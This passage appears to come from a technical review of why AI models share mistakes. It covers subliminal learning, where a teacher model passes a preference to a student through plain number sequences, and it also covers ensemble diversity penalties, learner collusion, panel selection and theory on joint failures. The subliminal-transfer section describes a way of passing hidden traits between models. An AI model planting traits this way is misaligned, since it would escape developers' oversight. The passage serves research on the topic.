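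Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. In a simplified version of the argument, both begin with the same parameters, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each parameter on each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

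$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, even if the inputs are only numbers. If the student starts with different parameters from the teacher, its outputs respond differently to changes in those parameters, so the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started independently, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

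Newer experiments contradict that. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting parameters, data order, pretraining corpus, size and architecture of base language models, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them for transfer to occur. Shared starting parameters may still make transfer stronger. The paper also found that transfer doesn't depend on LoRA, which conflicts with the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

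*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often became more likely to show either their teacher's trait or a related one. Two students of the same teacher could therefore end up with similar but not identical preferences.

Greater capability probably doesn't explain these results, although none of the experiments matched students on capability. Training on number sequences teaches a model little about answering questions, and preferring cats doesn't make it more accurate. The results therefore give some reason to think that learning from a common teacher can make models more alike for reasons other than capability. But the researchers deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary distillation passes on ordinary mistakes.

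## Can training push models apart without making them less capable?

Most of the evidence so far concerns training choices that developers made for other reasons. A more direct test is to train models to differ and see whether they stay as accurate. If they do, similarity can change separately from capability. Goel and colleagues describe separating the two as an open problem. Researchers have tried training models to differ for decades, mainly to improve ensembles.

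### Average error minus diversity

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in 1994 how differences between models help an ensemble. Suppose $M$ models make predictions $f_1, \dots, f_M$ of a true value $y$, and the ensemble predicts their mean, $\bar f$. Then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the models' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the mean prediction $\bar f$. This follows from writing each error $f_j - y$ as $(f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it, and averaging over the models. The cross term vanishes because the differences $f_j - \bar f$ add up to zero.

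For example, suppose two models predict 8 and 14 when the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 11, and each model is 3 away from it, so diversity is 9. The ensemble's squared error is $10 - 9 = 1$.

If the predictions are instead 3 and 19, diversity rises to 64, but the average individual error rises to 65, so the ensemble's error is still 1. The models are much less alike, but each is far less accurate and the ensemble is no better.

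### Learner collusion

This empty kind of diversity can arise when researchers train an ensemble's members together. A general training objective is the average individual error minus $\beta$ times the diversity. If two models predict $11 - d$ and $11 + d$, the objective in the example is

$$(1 + d^2) - \beta d^2 = 1 + (1-\beta)\,d^2.$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, moving the models' predictions apart makes the objective worse. When $\beta$ is 1, the objective is the ensemble's own error, and the distance between the predictions doesn't affect it. When $\beta$ is above 1, moving the predictions further apart improves the objective without limit. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that this last problem occurs with almost any loss function that has no upper limit.

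Jeffares and colleagues tried eight architectures on ImageNet, and each time independent training gave a more accurate ensemble than joint training with $\beta$ set to 1. Five ResNet-18 models reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Joint training did worse even though setting $\beta$ to 1 trains the models directly on the ensemble's error, which is what its users care about.

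They attribute this to what they call learner collusion, in which the models' errors grow in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. The training objective doesn't discourage such errors. In tests on four regression datasets, diversity rose sharply as $\beta$ approached 1. Much of it came from some models always predicting too high and others too low. Subtracting each model's constant offset left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but removed about half the diversity. Dropping a few models at random also increased the error much more than it did in ensembles of independently trained models, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled.

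### More disagreement, but the same shared mistakes

Similarity scores for right and wrong answers can improve just as emptily. Return to the pair of models that are each right on 80 of 100 questions and both wrong on 10, and suppose a diversity penalty changes the second model in one of two ways:

| | Second model right | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
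| Before the penalty | 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.375 |
| Ten new errors | 70 | 10 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Five errors moved to other questions | 80 | 5 | 30 | 0.06 |

Both changes lower error consistency and make the models differ on 30 questions instead of 20. Moving the existing errors also removes some shared mistakes, but adding ten new errors does not, because they fall on questions that the first model gets right. Both models still get the same 10 questions wrong after that change.

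To show whether training has made models less similar without making them less capable, researchers need to report each model's accuracy and how often both models fail on the same question. Lower similarity is a clear gain if joint failures become rarer and accuracy holds up. If joint failures and accuracy both fall, the value depends on how the models are used. A less accurate model may still be a good checker if it catches more mistakes, but it will also raise more false alarms. Disagreement has no value in itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that models can agree on almost everything and still avoid failing together.

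### Penalties in image classifiers

Training models to make different predictions usually improved ensembles of small neural networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four methods to encourage or discourage differences between predictions. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to 29%. On ImageNet, a strong penalty that encouraged diversity lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 models from 71.5% to 70.2%.

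Abe and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's effect on correct predictions. No one knows during training which test images a model will get wrong, so the penalty also pushes apart predictions that would have been right. Suppose three models each give 99% probability to the correct category. They can differ much only if at least one of those probabilities falls. If one falls to 40%, the ensemble's average probability falls to about 79%. Large classifiers make many confident, correct predictions, so the penalty can hurt them more.

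Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing models. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the models were equally good, which is consistent with what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found for ensembles of differently trained models. But using better models helped far more, even though they were more alike.

A penalty on similar activations gave a more encouraging result. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, first trained a ResNet-34 classifier normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained another while a separate component tried to predict its activations from those of the finished model. The better this component could predict them, the larger the penalty. The results for pairs of models, with the penalty at any of four layers, were:

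| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.52 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Accuracy of the newer model | 94.7% | 94.3–94.6% |
| Accuracy of the two-model ensemble | 95.4% | 95.5–95.7% |

These figures imply that the share of images both models got wrong fell from about 2.9% to between 2.5% and 2.6%. The newer model's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. The reduction in shared mistakes looks real but small, since independent errors would coincide on only about 0.3% of images. Most of the overlap in errors remained even after activations in the middle layers became almost completely dissimilar, so most of it didn't depend on the kind of similarity the penalty removed.

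Wald and colleagues also found that models trained to differ from a normal model were even less similar to one another. So if several developers tried to move away from the same model, they might not all end up with the same alternative. However, training each new model required the earlier models' activations, which competing developers usually don't share.

### Penalties in language models

These image experiments are mainly of historical interest, and newer work on language models has found even less benefit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* tested a penalty in ensembles of different sizes.

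In that 2026 paper, the penalty made the models' predictions differ more at every model size. But it also increased each model's own loss, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. The paper calls the penalty pointless for this reason.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared a wider range of methods. Each ensemble contained small language models trained on a collection of simple stories. Yunis then measured the ensemble's loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar words but covers different topics. Lower numbers are better:

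| Training method | Loss on Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Independent training | 7.68 |
| Penalties on similar activations | 7.69–7.72 |
| Penalties on similar outputs | 7.66–7.69 |
| Extra weight on words that earlier models found hard | 7.65–7.66 |

The results varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs, and Yunis found no significant improvement from any of the methods. The activation penalty made the models' activations less alike, but the gradients, which determine how training would change each model next, stayed as similar as they were without the penalty. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty while still making much the same predictions.

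The same kind of penalty had worked on images. When Yunis trained a simple classifier on the ensemble's activations to recognise new categories, the penalty raised the classifier's accuracy from 29.8% to 35.7%. The penalties may have failed on language because predicting text takes up more of a model's capacity, leaving less room for alternative solutions. Neither experiment measured how often the models made the same mistakes, so the penalties may still have removed some shared mistakes in the language models, even though they didn't improve the ensemble.

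Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) report a clearer benefit, but within a single model, in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. They adapted a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to process each input in several parallel streams, and penalised correlations between the streams' activations. With the best number of streams for each test, scores on six tests of hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported) rose by an average of 14.6%. Scores on knowledge and general language tests barely changed.

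The version with the least similar streams did not perform best. Among versions with four streams, one with a similarity index of 0.15 improved by 4.9%, while one with an index of 0.41 improved by 12.8%. The second version also differed in having added parameters only in its attention layers. In another test, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar made the streams of a finished model more alike by copying activations between them. Scores fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the copying itself may have caused some of that drop.

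Rewards for diversity can even encourage a model to get worse. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from an objective that adds up the models' performance and subtracts a penalty for each pair of good models that behave alike. For a model $k$ with performance $f_k$, the benefit of a small improvement is

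$$W_k = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\;e^{-D_{ki}^2/\ell^2},$$

where $D_{ki}$ is the difference in behaviour between models $k$ and $i$, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the penalty fades with that difference. If five equally good models behave identically, $W_k$ is $1 - 4/2 = -1$, so the objective rewards each of them for performing worse. Hedayatian and colleagues found that negative values made training highly unstable, so they fixed the weight on performance at 1. They also applied the revised method to language models learning mathematics. But the method separates models only on behaviours that the researcher has specified, and models can differ in those while failing on the same problems.

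### Choosing models that already differ

Users can avoid the drawbacks of a diversity penalty by choosing a panel from models that are already trained. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the best panel for yes-or-no questions would contain the most accurate models if their errors were independent, so users have reason to consider more than accuracy only when errors are correlated.

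Tieman and Markou used their text-compression measure to find the 200 panels whose members wrote most differently, and compared them with equally capable panels. When panels answered by majority vote, the more varied ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. On MMLU-Pro, they gave about 0.9 fewer wrong answers and 0.9 more correct ones per 100 questions.

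The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard test. The varied panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. This is an improvement if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as it might be in medicine. The comparison across the ten benchmarks is good evidence that lower similarity can be useful at a given level of capability, although it doesn't show which training choices made the models differ.

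### What a single dataset can't provide

Even a perfect diversity penalty couldn't supply information that is missing from the training data. Cohen and colleagues study this limit mathematically by asking how often several models that learn from one dataset will all fail on the same person. For their main result, they assume that each case has one of two labels, that the labels are always correct, that the training examples are independent draws from the population, and that at least one of the rules under consideration is perfectly accurate.

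In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of a joint failure to $\gamma$ provably grows in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$. For example, suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn to recognise only from examples. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and training ten models on the dataset instead of one doesn't change that chance. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200.

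If more data are available, developers can train each model on a separate sample. Suppose a model trained on one sample fails on a particular person with probability $q$. Then $t$ models trained on separate samples of that size all fail on that person with probability $q^t$. Splitting a fixed dataset is less attractive because each model learns from fewer examples, which usually raises $q$. Even so, Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, in the worst case, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails.

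New seeds can also help when the data contain enough information. Cohen and colleagues proved this for training methods whose prediction for a person rarely changes when the dataset changes but the seed stays the same. If two datasets give different predictions with probability at most $\rho$, and $q$ is below one half, then $k$ runs with new seeds all fail with probability at most

$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

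This bound holds for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets. With $q = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.01$, for at least 90% of datasets, three runs all fail at most 0.8% of the time. But methods this stable can need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples unless a developer needs the stability for another reason.

The theory doesn't cover open-ended text or incorrect labels, so its bounds don't apply directly to chatbots. One of its simpler results is still relevant, because developers often fine-tune several chatbots from the same base model. Suppose that after fine-tuning, half of base models fail on some question 20% of the time and the other half never fail. Two models fine-tuned independently from separate, randomly chosen bases fail together 1% of the time. If they share a base, they fail together 2% of the time on average, even though each model's average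 failure rate is still 10%. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't remove a weakness that comes from the base model.
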